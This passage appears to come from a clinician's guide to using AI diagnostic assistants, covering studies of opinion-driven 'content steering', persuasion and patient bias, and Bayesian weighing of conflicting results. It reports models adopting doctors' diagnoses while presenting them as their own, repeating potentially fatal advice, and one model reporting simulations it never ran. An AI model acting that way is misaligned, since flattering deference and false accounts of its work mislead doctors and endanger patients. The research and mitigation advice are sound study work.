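The model drew on the clinician's work despite instructions to carry out its own analysis and not to mimic the clinician. The share of runs in which at least three of the model's diagnoses matched the expert's rose from 65.8% without the notes to 93.5% with them. For next steps, the share rose from 20.3% to 53.8%.

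Lopez and colleagues use the term "content steering" for cases where the model adopts diagnoses or plans that the clinician supplied and that it would not have produced alone. Identifying it requires a comparison with the model's unaided answer, because two competent readers of the same case often agree. The model also presents the clinician's suggestions as its own analysis, which makes steering harder to notice than open flattery.

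Averaged across the configurations, the correct diagnosis appeared on the model's list 20.4 percentage points more often with the expert's notes and 5.4 points less often with the misleading notes. The loss from misleading notes varied by model, from almost nothing for Gemini 3 Pro to 29.8 points for GPT-4o. GPT-5 lost 10.4 points without its reasoning mode and between 1.7 and 4.4 points at the higher reasoning settings.

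These misleading notes were artificial, so Lopez and colleagues also gave GPT-4o the notes that 28 clinicians had written on six cases in an earlier trial. Of the 92 sets of notes, 25 lacked both the correct diagnosis and the steps needed to reach it. Those 25 came from five of the cases. GPT-4o still listed the correct diagnosis every time in three of them, but the rate fell from 100% to 77.5% in the fourth and from 90.0% to 2.2% in the fifth. An average across cases can therefore hide one in which the assistant almost always misses a diagnosis that the doctor missed.

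The models also repeated misleading next steps. Clinicians rated 246 of these steps by how much they could harm the patient, from mild to fatal. The table shows how many of the 246 the models repeated, averaged across the 21 configurations.

| Possible harm | Repeated in at least one of 20 runs | Repeated in more than half of the runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 58.4% | 21.8% |
| Moderate | 54.6% | 23.0% |
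| Severe | 41.0% | 9.7% |
| Death | 32.1% | 5.3% |

Most models filtered out the worst suggestions better than the mild ones, though far from completely. The middle column overstates the risk from a single answer, because it counts any suggestion that appeared in at least one of 20 runs. Still, a doctor who mentions a dangerous plan and then sees it in the assistant's list has learned very little about whether it is safe.

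### What the assistant's agreement is worth

An assistant's agreement can be treated like a test result, with a likelihood ratio that compares how often it agrees when the doctor is right and when the doctor is wrong. An experiment by Lopez and colleagues gives rough figures for an assistant that disagrees at first and then changes its answer. They had the clinician argue for the correct diagnosis when a model had chosen a wrong one, and for a plausible wrong diagnosis when the model had chosen correctly. GPT-4o switched to the correct diagnosis in 100% of runs and to the wrong one in 97.0%. The ratio is 100 / 97, or about 1.03, so a doctor who began with even odds of being right would have a 51% chance after persuading GPT-4o.

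GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting was much harder to persuade. It switched to the correct diagnosis in 26.3% of runs and to the wrong one in 6.2%, a ratio of about 4.2, which would raise the same doctor's confidence from 50% to 81%. The ratio and the resulting confidence are only approximate because the two rates come from different sets of runs and leave out cases where doctor and model are both wrong. GPT-5's resistance to persuasion also meant that it rejected a sound correction almost three times in four.

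When a clinician argued for a wrong diagnosis, giving reasons didn't consistently make the assistant more or less likely to give up a correct one. GPT-5 without reasoning gave up the correct diagnosis in 45.7% of runs when the clinician gave reasons and in 16.5% when the clinician merely asserted the wrong one. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 42.9% with reasons and 73.9% without. A doctor therefore can't judge from the tone of a debate how much the assistant's eventual agreement means. Having the assistant list its diagnoses before it sees the doctor's list avoids this problem, because any overlap can't come from copying.

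### Stating doubt and repeating the question

If the doctor has already shared an opinion with the model, or the hospital's software does so automatically, two precautions can reduce its effect. The simpler one is to admit doubt. Lopez and colleagues put a short statement before the clinician's notes, beginning "I am not confident in my diagnostic reasoning for this case", and asked the model to reason independently. They tested this, a system prompt that described the user as an inexperienced clinician, and the two combined on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash.

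The statement of doubt restored the accuracy that the models had lost with misleading notes. Sonnet 4.5, for example, listed the correct diagnosis in 70.5% of runs alone, 67.3% with the misleading notes, and 73.0% when the clinician also expressed doubt. The models kept the benefit of expert notes. Across the three strategies, the share of severely harmful steps that the models repeated in most runs fell from 7.7% to 0.5%.

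The improvement was much less certain for potentially fatal steps. The share repeated in most runs fell only from 3.7% to 2.9%, and one strategy increased the share that GPT-5 repeated at least once from 40.7% to 51.9%. The published example of a prompt with misleading notes after the statement of doubt actually contains the expert's diagnoses and next steps. This is probably a copying mistake, because the models' accuracy in that condition stayed near their unaided level, well below their accuracy with expert notes. A hospital should still repeat the test before relying on the wording.

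The other precaution is to run the same request several times in separate conversations and keep only the next steps that recur in most of them. Suppose a harmful step has a probability *p* of appearing in any one run. In five independent runs, the probability that it appears at least three times is

10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵.

The step passes the filter about 6% of the time if *p* is 20% and about 94% of the time if *p* is 80%. The filter removes advice the model gives erratically and keeps advice it gives consistently, whether or not that advice is good.

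The right-hand column of the table above shows the results of this filter with 20 runs. Potentially fatal steps fell from 32.1% to 5.3% on average, although about 30% of them remained in GPT-4o and 33% in LLaMA-3.3-70B, another older model. The filter also removed 20.5% of the expert's helpful steps. Twenty runs are impractical by hand, so this filter is mainly for software to apply. It also suits actions better than diagnoses, because a dangerous disease that appears in only one list out of five may be the addition the doctor needs.

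### Passing on other people's opinions

Many cases reach the assistant with opinions from a referring doctor, a specialist or a family member. In ROUNDS, Fang and colleagues tested how much the source of an opinion matters. Each of seven models received all the evidence in a MINT case and gave a diagnosis. It then received a message that other people favoured a particular wrong diagnosis, and had to reconsider. These people were either experienced clinicians who had independently reviewed the case or neighbours with no medical training. The message added no clinical findings, and the model could decline to give a diagnosis.

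Every model was less accurate when given the clinicians' opinion than when given the neighbours', by 4.6 to 38.2 percentage points. GPT-5-mini's accuracy was 72.8% with the neighbours' opinion, about the same as with no opinion, and 58.7% with the clinicians'. MedGemma-27B, a medical model, scored 61.8% with the neighbours' opinion and 25.0% with the clinicians'. When GPT-5-mini changed a correct diagnosis to a wrong one after receiving the clinicians' opinion, the new diagnosis was the one they had suggested 87.9% of the time. It declined to answer much less often than it switched diagnoses.

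Besides coming from a different source, the clinicians' message sounded more certain than the neighbours' and claimed an independent review. When Fang and colleagues changed only the description of the source, GPT-5-mini scored 71.8% with the neighbours and 64.9% with the clinicians. The description alone therefore seems to account for about half of that model's original gap. Nobody ran this check on the other models.

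Fang and colleagues also described to the models panels of five clinicians who disagreed, some favoring the correct diagnosis and the rest a wrong one. GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose from 64.3% when one clinician was right to 72.2%, 82.3% and 90.1% when two, three and four were. Sonnet 4.6, tested on only 50 cases, got 84.0% right with no panel, 62.0% when four of the five clinicians were wrong, and 96.0% when four were right.

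In a further test, GPT-5-mini was 82.9% accurate when it was given both diagnoses without being told who supported them. Its accuracy fell to 62.4% when it was also told how the clinicians were split, with only one in five favouring the correct diagnosis. This is a good reason to tell the assistant which diagnoses are in dispute, and on what grounds, but not how many clinicians favour each. Reporting each clinician's view separately may also help. With one in five favouring the correct diagnosis, this raised the accuracy of Qwen3.8-27B from 46.0% to 63.8%, though it made little difference to GPT-5-mini.

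Patients bring their own diagnoses. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026) had an AI program play patients in 1,273 exam cases. In the biased version, the patient believed in a plausible wrong diagnosis and stressed the symptoms that fitted it, while still reporting the others. After three rounds of conversation, the model being tested chose from four options. Accuracy fell by 7.0 percentage points for Gemini 1.5 Pro and by 39.0 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which ended at 25.0%, the level of random guessing. Between 46.7% and 81.0% of the errors matched the patient's belief, compared with the third expected by chance.

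All six of those models are old, and the prompts meant to protect them helped little. The best prompt, which told the model to consider all relevant medical aspects, recovered 2.5 to 5.5 points. Handing the finished conversation to a separate reasoning model, o1-mini, raised accuracy by 9.7 to 38.7 points for five of the six but slightly lowered it for GPT-4o. Much of that gain must come from o1-mini being better at diagnosis. When o1-mini conducted the biased conversations itself, it scored 85.1%, compared with at most 75.5% when it diagnosed from other models' conversations. Apparently, even a better model can't fully make up for a poor conversation it is handed.

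Newer models resist pressure from patients better, but not completely. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, which power free consumer chat services, on 1,391 cases. The simulated patient repeated a belief three times without adding any findings. When the belief was wrong but close to the truth, Sonnet 5 adopted it in 10.7% of conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7%. They changed their leading diagnosis far more often, whether to the patient's belief or to another diagnosis, in 29.5% and 41.5% of conversations. The models ran with their reasoning modes off, so a doctor using those modes might see fewer changes.

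When the patient mildly disagreed without naming another diagnosis, the nine models changed their leading diagnosis in 65.0% of conversations on average. A neutral follow-up question caused the fewest changes in seven of the nine. This matters to doctors too, because "Are you sure?" is a natural way to check an answer. Asking which finding fits the leading diagnosis least well is safer. In the study by Lopez and colleagues, the statement of doubt that helped was about the clinician's own list, not the assistant's.

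### When an opinion is evidence

There is a good case for telling the assistant what the doctor thinks. On a ward, the doctor has seen the patient, so their opinion may reflect details that never reached the record, such as a grey complexion or a hesitation over one question. In these experiments, by contrast, the written case contained all the evidence, so an opinion could add only someone's interpretation of it.

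Other doctors' votes can also be evidence. Suppose two diagnoses are equally likely at the start, and each doctor independently picks the correct one 70% of the time (an invented figure). Each vote has a likelihood ratio of 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.3. With a split of three to two, opposing votes cancel and leave one, so the majority is right 70% of the time. With four to one, three votes remain, and the probability is about 93%. It is therefore reasonable, up to a point, for a model to give more weight to four doctors than to three, or to doctors than to neighbours. ROUNDS made wrong majorities as common as right ones, which is presumably not the case in real panels. But the calculation holds only if the doctors judged independently. Three doctors who have read the same referral letter may provide little more evidence than one.

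The figures from Lopez and colleagues seem to favour disclosure as well. If expert notes add 20.4 points and misleading notes take away 5.4, disclosure improves the assistant's list on average whenever the doctor's own list contains the correct diagnosis more than about one time in five:

20.4*q* = 5.4(1 − *q*), so *q* ≈ 0.21.

This calculation is flawed because it counts diagnoses the doctor already had. If the correct disease is on the doctor's list, the assistant adds nothing to the combined list by naming it too. If it is missing, only the assistant can supply it, and sharing the doctor's opinion beforehand makes that less likely. Expert notes did help the models rank the correct diagnosis first, so sharing an opinion has some benefit. The doctor can get that benefit without the loss by sharing the opinion after the assistant has produced its own list.

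### A procedure, with an example

Lopez and colleagues recommend asking the model first if it conforms easily. The following procedure extends that advice to the other findings. No one has tested the whole procedure with doctors and real patients.

1. Write down your own differential before reading the assistant's, because its advice can sway you as well.
2. Send all the findings available so far, including normal results, findings that don't fit, and tests still pending. Describe what you saw or heard, and remove diagnoses from pasted notes, referral letters and test requests. Keep established past illnesses, which are part of the history.
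3. Then ask for a differential, with the findings for and against each diagnosis and the tests that would separate them. Save the answer.
4. Disclose your own list and your reasons, and say that you may be wrong. Add colleagues' and the patient's suggestions without counting votes or citing seniority.
5. Ask the assistant to compare the lists and mark where each item came from. If a diagnosis has moved up, look for the finding that justifies it. If there is none, keep the original ranking.
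6. When new results arrive, start a new conversation with the full findings. The old one contains everybody's opinions.

In an invented example, suppose that this time the doctor of the 60-year-old man with three weeks of fever suspects rheumatoid arthritis with complications and is thinking of starting steroids. She writes down both the suspicion and the plan but leaves them out of her first message to the assistant. The message gives all the findings from his first visit. It adds that his hands have ached for a month, that no joint is swollen, and that nobody has yet taken blood cultures. It ends: "List the diagnoses that could explain these findings, with the evidence for and against each. Mark any that would be dangerous to miss, and say which tests would best separate them."

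The assistant puts endocarditis first, leukaemia second and rheumatoid arthritis fourth, and suggests blood cultures and a microscope examination of the blood cells. The doctor saves this list. In her second message she writes: "I had put rheumatoid arthritis first because of his hands, and was considering steroids. I am not confident in this and may be wrong. Compare my list with yours, mark which of us suggested each item, and tell me what harm my plan could do if one of the other diagnoses is correct."

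Suppose the assistant now moves rheumatoid arthritis to the top and calls steroids a reasonable start. The first message already mentioned the aching hands, so the assistant has no new evidence, only the clinician's opinion. She ignores the new ranking and goes back to the saved list. Steroids could worsen an untreated heart valve infection, so she withholds them and sends the blood cultures that day.

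## Weighing test results that contradict one another

Suppose instead that the 60-year-old man with the fever had negative blood cultures and a positive test for rheumatoid factor, an antibody common in rheumatoid arthritis. His murmur and enlarged spleen would still suggest endocarditis, but the laboratory results would seem to favour arthritis.

Before weighing the results, the doctor should check whether each one could have another explanation. Another doctor may have given the man antibiotics last week, which can keep bacteria from growing in a culture while they survive on the heart valve. Endocarditis can also cause a positive rheumatoid factor by itself. If both happened, endocarditis alone explains everything, and taking the results at face value would have led the doctor away from that diagnosis.

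### Why results disagree

| Possible cause | Example | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| False positive or false negative | Skin bacteria contaminate one culture bottle | Look up how often the test errs; repeat it or use a different kind of test |
| Sample or patient mix-up | The result belongs to the man in the next bed | Compare names, dates of birth and earlier results; take a new sample |
| Test taken too early or too late | Troponin, a marker of heart damage, is still normal soon after a heart attack begins | Compare the collection time with the onset of symptoms; repeat at the right interval |
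| Treatment masking a sign | Antibiotics keep a culture negative | Go through all recent drugs with their dates, including those from other doctors |
| Two diseases at once | A man with rheumatoid arthritis also has endocarditis | See whether each disease explains findings that the other can't; test for each |
| Diagnosis not on the list | A third disease causes both results | List the findings that no candidate explains well; ask what would produce them together |

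Checking the label, the collection time and the drug chart takes minutes, so it makes sense to do that before ordering another test. Repeating a test catches a contaminated bottle or a swapped tube, but it won't help if the patient's own condition is causing the misleading result. For example, a man whose endocarditis produces rheumatoid factor will probably test positive again tomorrow. He needs a test that works differently, such as an ultrasound scan of the heart.

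The more extreme the contradiction, the more seriously a doctor should consider a mistake. Suppose, using invented figures, that a patient certainly has a disease that produces a particular result once in 1,000 tests. The laboratory swaps one sample in 200, and 30% of the other patients whose blood could be tested by mistake would have that result. In 200,000 tests, the 199,000 correctly labelled samples produce the result 199 times, and the 1,000 swapped ones produce it 300 times. When the doctor sees the result, there is about a 60% chance that the blood came from someone else.

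An assistant can't read the label on the tube, and it may not question a strange result. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) gave nine models questions about treatments and reports of clinical trials. In the reports, they replaced the real treatment with a made-up word, an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object or a poison. The models mostly accepted the altered evidence. Even when told to be sceptical, they answered "uncertain" on average less than 13 percentage points more often than for the real treatments. The models included GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both well behind today's best, and the questions were not about diagnosis. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) is closer to diagnosis because it inserts findings that support the wrong disease.

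A model's uncertainty also doesn't reliably reveal that two tests conflict. In *Distinguishing Extraction Failures and Clinical Discordance with LLM Uncertainty on Radiology Reports* (2026), language models read reports of a CT scan and an invasive angiogram (in which a doctor injects dye through a catheter) of the same coronary arteries. The two examinations disagreed about whether the vessel was obstructed in 476 of 1,641 vessels (29.0%). The models were highly uncertain about 43.7% of those vessels, but also about 46.3% of the vessels on which the examinations agreed. A clear report can still conflict with another one, so a doctor should put both into the same request and ask directly whether they agree.

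An assistant may also treat coexisting diseases as competing diagnoses, as GPT-5.6 seemed to do in CLIMB. Even a long list of candidates may omit the correct diagnosis. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology*, Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues (2026) worked with 70 difficult cases, each with a list of 5 to 18 diagnoses that AI systems had proposed in an earlier study. The correct diagnosis was missing from 18 of the 70 lists. That proportion should be lower in ordinary practice, because most of these cases came from published reports of rare diseases or hard-to-distinguish alternatives.

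### Three diagnoses and two conflicting findings

If the results survive these checks, the doctor has to weigh them. The method is the one used earlier for a single test, extended to several diagnoses. For each diagnosis, multiply its starting probability by the probability of each finding in patients who have that disease:

P(*d* | A, B) ∝ P(*d*) × P(A | *d*) × P(B | *d*)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The products don't add up to 1, so the last step is to divide each by their total.

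In this example with invented figures, three diagnoses have starting probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. Finding A is typical of the first and finding B of the second. The results are rounded.

| | First diagnosis | Second diagnosis | Third diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Probability of finding A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Probability of finding B | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
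| After A alone | 74% | 11% | 15% |
| After B alone | 15% | 62% | 24% |
| After both | 35% | 37% | 28% |

For the last row, the products are 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.040 for the first diagnosis, 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.042 for the second and 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.032 for the third. They add up to 0.114, so the probability of the first diagnosis is 0.040 / 0.114, or 35%.

A doctor who saw only finding A would be fairly confident in the first diagnosis, and one who saw only B would lean towards the second. When both findings are present, no diagnosis stands out. The order of the findings makes no difference, because multiplication gives the same product in either order. If an assistant gives the first diagnosis a 60% probability when A arrives first, and the second diagnosis 60% when B arrives first, at least one of the answers is wrong.

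The combined evidence raises the probability of the third diagnosis from 20% to 28%, the largest relative increase of any diagnosis, although neither finding is typical of it. This happens because the third diagnosis makes both findings moderately likely, while each of the others makes one of them unlikely. When results conflict, a disease that fits all the findings moderately well can overtake one that fits only half of them very well.

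The same reasoning applies to a disease nobody has listed. Suppose the doctor sets aside 5% for "something else" and scales down the other three probabilities so that the total stays at 100%. If an unlisted disease would produce finding A 80% of the time and finding B 70% of the time, its probability rises to about one in five. Nobody can know those two figures for an unnamed disease, but the calculation shows why the doctor should widen the search when findings contradict each other, even if the original list seemed complete.

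### When the findings are not independent

The calculation assumes that the findings are independent given the diagnosis: among patients with the same disease, those who have finding A are no more or less likely than the rest to have finding B. This assumption is often false. The results of two blood tests for inflammation tend to rise together, and a labeling mistake on a tube of blood affects both tests run on it.

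Suppose the doctor receives a third result that measures finding A in another way. It adds no information, so the probabilities should stay at 35%, 37% and 28%. Multiplying by the figures for A a second time changes them to 60%, 16% and 24%, and the contradiction seems resolved. INTERNIST-1 made this mistake when it counted related findings twice. According to *BayesPath* (2026), which describes an AI system for examining tissue slides, software can reduce this error by giving each observation less influence. If two findings are complete duplicates, taking the square root of each one's probabilities gives the right answer. If they are partial duplicates, someone has to judge how much they overlap.

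When findings depend on each other, the combination can also be more informative than its parts. In the table, A and B each occur in 40% of patients with the third disease. If they always occur together in those patients, the chance of seeing both is 40% rather than 16%. With the other diagnoses unchanged, the probability of the third disease then rises to 49%, clearly the highest. A doctor who knows that this pair is characteristic of the disease will reach a better estimate than simple multiplication gives.

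### A scan that contradicts the doctor's suspicion

Contradictory evidence has been well studied in pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. The PIOPED II study tested CT angiography, a scan that shows those arteries, at eight centres between 2001 and 2003. *Multidetector Computed Tomography for Acute Pulmonary Embolism* (Stein, Fowler and colleagues, 2006) compared the scans of 824 patients with a reference diagnosis based on other tests. Before the scan, doctors assessed how likely an embolism was with the Wells score, which gives points for signs and risk factors.

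After excluding 51 unclear scans, the PIOPED II study found that CT had a sensitivity of 83% and a specificity of 96% for pulmonary embolism. *Multidetector CT Accurate for Some Pulmonary Embolisms* (Ebell, 2006) gives likelihood ratios of 19.6 for a positive scan and 0.18 for a negative one. CT is a strong test by the usual standards, but *PIOPED II*, Wiki Journal Club's summary of the study, shows that its reliability depended heavily on how strongly the doctor already suspected an embolism.

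| Suspicion before the scan | Positive scans that were right | Negative scans that were right |
|---|---|---|
| High | 96% | 60% |
| Intermediate | 92% | 89% |
| Low | 58% | 96% |

The scan was right 96% of the time when it agreed with the doctor's suspicion, but only about 60% of the time when it didn't. Treating every positive scan would have put many low-suspicion patients on blood thinners unnecessarily, and trusting every negative scan would have sent home some high-suspicion patients who had a clot in the lungs. Stein and colleagues call for additional testing in both situations. Scanning the leg veins as well raised the sensitivity to 90%, but the combined scan still couldn't settle cases where it contradicted the doctor's assessment.

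The accuracy of a positive scan also depended on the size of the affected vessel. A positive scan was right 97% of the time when it showed a clot in a main or lobar artery, 68% in a smaller segmental vessel, and 25% in the still smaller subsegmental branches. An assistant therefore needs the wording of the radiologist's report, including where the clot is, rather than just "positive for embolism".

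The published likelihood ratios can't fully reproduce the table. Working backwards from the 58% gives low-suspicion patients a starting probability of about 7%, but working backwards from the 4% of negative scans that missed an embolism gives about 19% for the same group. Chance may explain some of the difference, or the scan may perform differently in patients who seem unlikely to have a clot. A likelihood ratio is an average over everyone in a study, so it may well not fit a patient whose results conflict.

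PIOPED II has other limits. Scanners have improved since the study, and the researchers excluded critically ill patients and those with kidney problems. The criteria for ruling out an embolism also relied partly on the Wells score, which may make clinical suspicion look more accurate than it was. The two summaries also disagree about how many patients had an embolism, with Wiki Journal Club giving 32% and Ebell giving 192 of 824, or 23%. Ebell's figure fits better because, combined with the published sensitivity and specificity, it matches the observed result that 86% of all positive scans were correct.

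### How models change their minds: script concordance tests

Medical schools use script concordance tests to measure this kind of judgement. Each question presents a short case and a suspected diagnosis, then adds one new fact. The test-taker rates how the fact changes the likelihood of that diagnosis, usually on a five-point scale from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely), with 0 for no change.

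A panel of experts takes the test, and each answer usually earns credit in proportion to how many of them chose it, so there is no single correct answer. If six of ten experts choose +1, three choose 0 and one chooses +2, then +1 earns a full point, 0 earns half a point and +2 earns a sixth.

McCoy and colleagues published the largest such test of language models in *NEJM AI* in 2025. It has 750 questions from ten collections in several countries. PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, a summary for clinicians, gives scores for five of the ten models. OpenAI's o3 came first with 67.8%, followed by GPT-4o with 63.9%, o1-preview with 58.2%, DeepSeek R1 with 55.5% and a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro with 52.1%. McCoy and colleagues compared the models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians. The reasoning models matched or beat the students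 on several exams but fell short of senior residents and attending physicians.

The models also overused the ends of the scale and often failed to recognise when a new fact should change nothing. In the three-diagnosis example, such a model would jump to the first diagnosis after finding A and then to the second after finding B.

In an earlier version of the study, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, GPT-4o scored higher than o1-preview, which surprised the researchers because o1-preview is a reasoning model. The PcMED Project suggests that training models to reason step by step may make them less flexible. That can't be the whole explanation, because o3 is also a reasoning model and scored highest. All these models are well behind the strongest in use in December 2026, so their scores are weak evidence of how today's assistants would rank against doctors.

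A more basic objection is that the experts can be wrong. If most of a panel overrates a finding, a test-taker who weighs it correctly loses points. The scale also has no numerical definition of "much more likely". Based on the accuracy figures in PIOPED II, a positive CT scan would raise a 10% probability of embolism to about 69%, which one expert might call +1 and another +2. The scoring can also reward caution for its own sake, because middling answers often get partial credit while extreme ones often get none. Some of the models' apparent overconfidence could therefore be a difference in how they use the scale. A better test would compare their answers with what the patients turned out to have.

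### Findings that matter only in combination

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SUP-MIMIC*, tested 13 models on real intensive-care records. One task used pairs of patients with similar measurements, only one of whom had a given disease. GPT-4o was correct for 67.7% of individual patients but got both patients right in only 36.6% of pairs, compared with 25% expected from coin tosses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got both right in 31.3% of pairs. Nearly all the models tended to answer "no disease", and a model with that tendency can do fairly well on individual patients while failing most pairs.

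Yu and colleagues also sorted 128,904 errors by the reasons the models gave. In 34.0% of them, the model noted individual clues but failed to combine findings that were decisive together, as in the 49% calculation above. In another 22.7%, it confused the main disease with a chronic one that the patient also had. These shares depend on the models' written explanations, which may not reflect how they reached their answers. The test may also have been unfair in places, because the models saw only measurements from the first 24 hours, while the correct answers came from diagnosis codes for the whole stay. Some diseases may not have been detectable yet.

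A smaller study found that models handled conflict better. Liao, Deng and Ren (2026), in *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis*, hid and revealed findings in every combination and measured how each combination changed a model's preference between diagnoses. Five medical reviewers then judged the validity of 130 of the strongest effects. Of the 40 that involved conflicting findings, they called 36 valid, 4 questionable and none invalid. Of the other 90, they judged 11 invalid, all of which involved the absence of a finding. For instance, the absence of recent travel made models favour asthma or Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder.

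The five models had only 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the effects came from structured, artificial cases. Still, the result suggests that when an assistant lists its reasons for a diagnosis, absent findings are the ones to check first. An absent finding can be good evidence against a disease that usually causes it, but it's seldom strong evidence for another disease.

### When the assistant sees its own earlier estimate

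Conflicting results often arrive days apart, and by then the conversation already contains an answer from the assistant. In an intensive-care study, Zeng and Zhang measured how that earlier answer affects the next one. The study included 2,000 patients, half of whom later needed a ventilator, and each patient had up to four assessments in the first 24 hours.

Zeng and Zhang made up the earlier estimates, which ranged from 10% to 90%, and gave no reasons for them. Each extra 10 points in the earlier estimate raised the new one by about 3 points, which adds up to the 26.2-point shift already mentioned. The effect was almost the same (24.5 points) in a second group of patients, who were at risk of needing drugs to support their blood pressure.

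A real difference in starting probability would justify a shift in the estimate, but the model was wrong to treat an unsupported number as one. When the number pointed away from the true outcome, the model's estimates were off by 58.8 points on average, compared with 32.6 when it pointed toward it. A doctor who pastes yesterday's AI estimate into today's request takes the same risk.

Zeng and Zhang also altered the patients' breathing rate, oxygen level and oxygen supply by matched amounts in both directions. The model's estimate nearly always moved in the right direction, and moved further for larger changes, but deterioration moved it more than improvement did. The largest deterioration raised the estimate by 45.2 points, while the matching improvement lowered it by 25.6. Some of that gap arises because an estimate near zero has little room to fall. After adjustment for this, the gap reversed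 slightly for the smallest changes but remained for the larger ones.

This tendency may be partly right, because equal changes in a measurement aren't always equally informative. A fall in oxygen saturation from 95% to 88% is much more alarming than a rise from 93% to 100% is reassuring. Still, the tendency could make an assistant slow to accept that a patient is recovering.

The two instructions that failed to restore reliable updating only slightly weakened the earlier estimate's influence. Putting the current data first reduced that influence by 1.4 points, without a significant gain in accuracy. The warning reduced it by 1.3 points but raised by about 4 points the share of assessments that were worse than if the model had never seen the earlier estimate.

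Zeng and Zhang then tried a rule outside the model, which they call Evidence-Validated Longitudinal Update (EVLU). It works as follows:

1. Ask for an estimate from the current data alone, and another that also takes the earlier assessment into account.
2. Compare seven measurements, such as oxygen level and blood acidity, with their previous values. Each counts as one vote for "worse", "better" or "no real change".
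3. Use the second estimate only if it differs from the first in the same direction as the votes, and by a margin of at least one, two or three votes. Otherwise keep the first.

When the rule required a two-vote margin, the share of changed estimates that got worse rather than better fell from 60.4% to 46.9%. But the rule accepted the second estimate in only 5.6% of assessments, and the results were no more accurate on average than if the model had ignored its earlier assessment. It is simpler for a doctor to start a new conversation with the full findings.

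All these interventions used Qwen3-8B, a small model, with its visible reasoning switched off. It predicted which patients would need a ventilator only slightly better than chance (an area under the curve of 0.545), so a stronger assistant may behave quite differently.

### Good arithmetic, doubtful inputs

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found direct evidence that reasoning helps models weigh results. They invented worlds with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments, so that models couldn't rely on memorised facts. They gave the models the starting probabilities and the exact rules for how likely each result was, then compared the models' updates with the correct ones. Without reasoning, the models went badly wrong after a few results. With reasoning switched on, recent open models came very close to the correct probabilities, and most of their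 remaining errors were arithmetic slips.

In a harder version that required simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised the problem but reported results from simulations it had never run. Once it could run code, its results were close to correct. The strongest assistants of December 2026 should therefore be able to do the three-diagnosis calculation if given the figures, especially when they can run code.

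Filbry and colleagues also found that when they asked for the probabilities of related events in separate conversations, the answers contradicted one another in more than half of the scenarios for almost every model and type of question. When they asked within a single conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A doctor who wants probabilities for three diagnoses should therefore ask for all three at once.

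In medicine, though, nobody supplies the figures, so the assistant has to estimate the pre-test probabilities itself. It can't use the probabilities it assigns to words, because those reflect how people write rather than how many patients like this one have the disease. Rare diseases, for example, appear far more often in published case reports than in practice.

Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, tested two open models, Mistral-7B and Llama 3 70B, on the records of 660 hospital patients. Physicians had established from the charts that 43% had sepsis, 16% an abnormal heart rhythm and 11% heart failure. The researchers asked the models whether each patient had each disease, with "A" for yes and "B" for no, and converted the models' probabilities for the two letters into a risk. Every risk was between 32.3% and 33.7%,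 and the risks distinguished patients with a disease from those without it no better than chance.

Asking the models to state a percentage worked no better. For heart failure, Llama 3's stated percentages differed from the true rates by 77 points on average. A conventional statistical program trained on the same records did better than either method on all three diseases. Both language models are old and weak by current standards, so newer ones won't make errors of the same size, but the distinction between the two kinds of probability will still apply.

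Newer models' probabilities can be informative, but how informative depends on the task. Madrid-García and colleagues tested several models that return a probability for each listed answer without writing any text. When one of them, Jev, gave its answer a probability of at least 90%, it was right 98.5% of the time on exam questions but 84.6% of the time on difficult rheumatology cases. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, used in the same way, was right in 95.5% of the rheumatology cases in which it was that confident. The rheumatology percentages exclude the 18 cases in which the correct diagnosis wasn't listed, and they are based on only about 13 confident answers from Jev and 22 from GPT-6 Luna. A hospital should therefore check how often an assistant that reports 90% confidence is right on the kinds of cases the hospital sees.

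### Auditing an update by hand

The doctor can check the assistant's inputs and arithmetic separately. Under *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, a good update should move in the right direction by the right amount, account for how common each disease is, and avoid counting related findings twice. The following steps build on those criteria, but no one has tested the steps as a whole.

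1. Write down a starting probability for each diagnosis before looking at the new result. Use a validated score or local figures if they exist, and leave a few per cent for a disease that isn't listed.
2. Check the label, the timing and recent treatment for each of the conflicting results.
3. Ask the assistant how likely each result is under every diagnosis, not just its favourite, and where the figures come from. Look up the ones that matter most.
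4. Group results that measure the same thing or come from the same sample, and count each group once.
5. Multiply and rescale, as in the table of three diagnoses. For a single disease, a chart called Fagan's nomogram avoids the arithmetic. As *Knowing Less After a Diagnostic Test* (2026) explains, the user draws a straight line from the pre-test probability through the likelihood ratio and reads off the post-test probability.
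6. Compare the result with the assistant's. If they differ, find the input responsible.
7. Change the least certain figure and calculate again. If the leading diagnosis changes, the evidence hasn't settled the matter.
8. Give the assistant the same findings in reverse order in a new conversation. The ranking should stay the same.

The seventh step matters most when results conflict, because the outcome can then depend on a single figure. In the three-diagnosis example, finding B had a probability of 0.1 under the first diagnosis. Changing that figure to 0.2 raises the probability of the first diagnosis from 35% to 52%, making it clearly the most probable, yet few published figures are precise enough to distinguish 0.1 from 0.2.

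Deleting one finding and checking whether the assistant's answer changes can reveal heavy reliance on that finding, but it misses the effects of findings in combination. Liao and colleagues detected none of the 11 invalid effects when they looked at findings one at a time, and only 4 when they looked at pairs.

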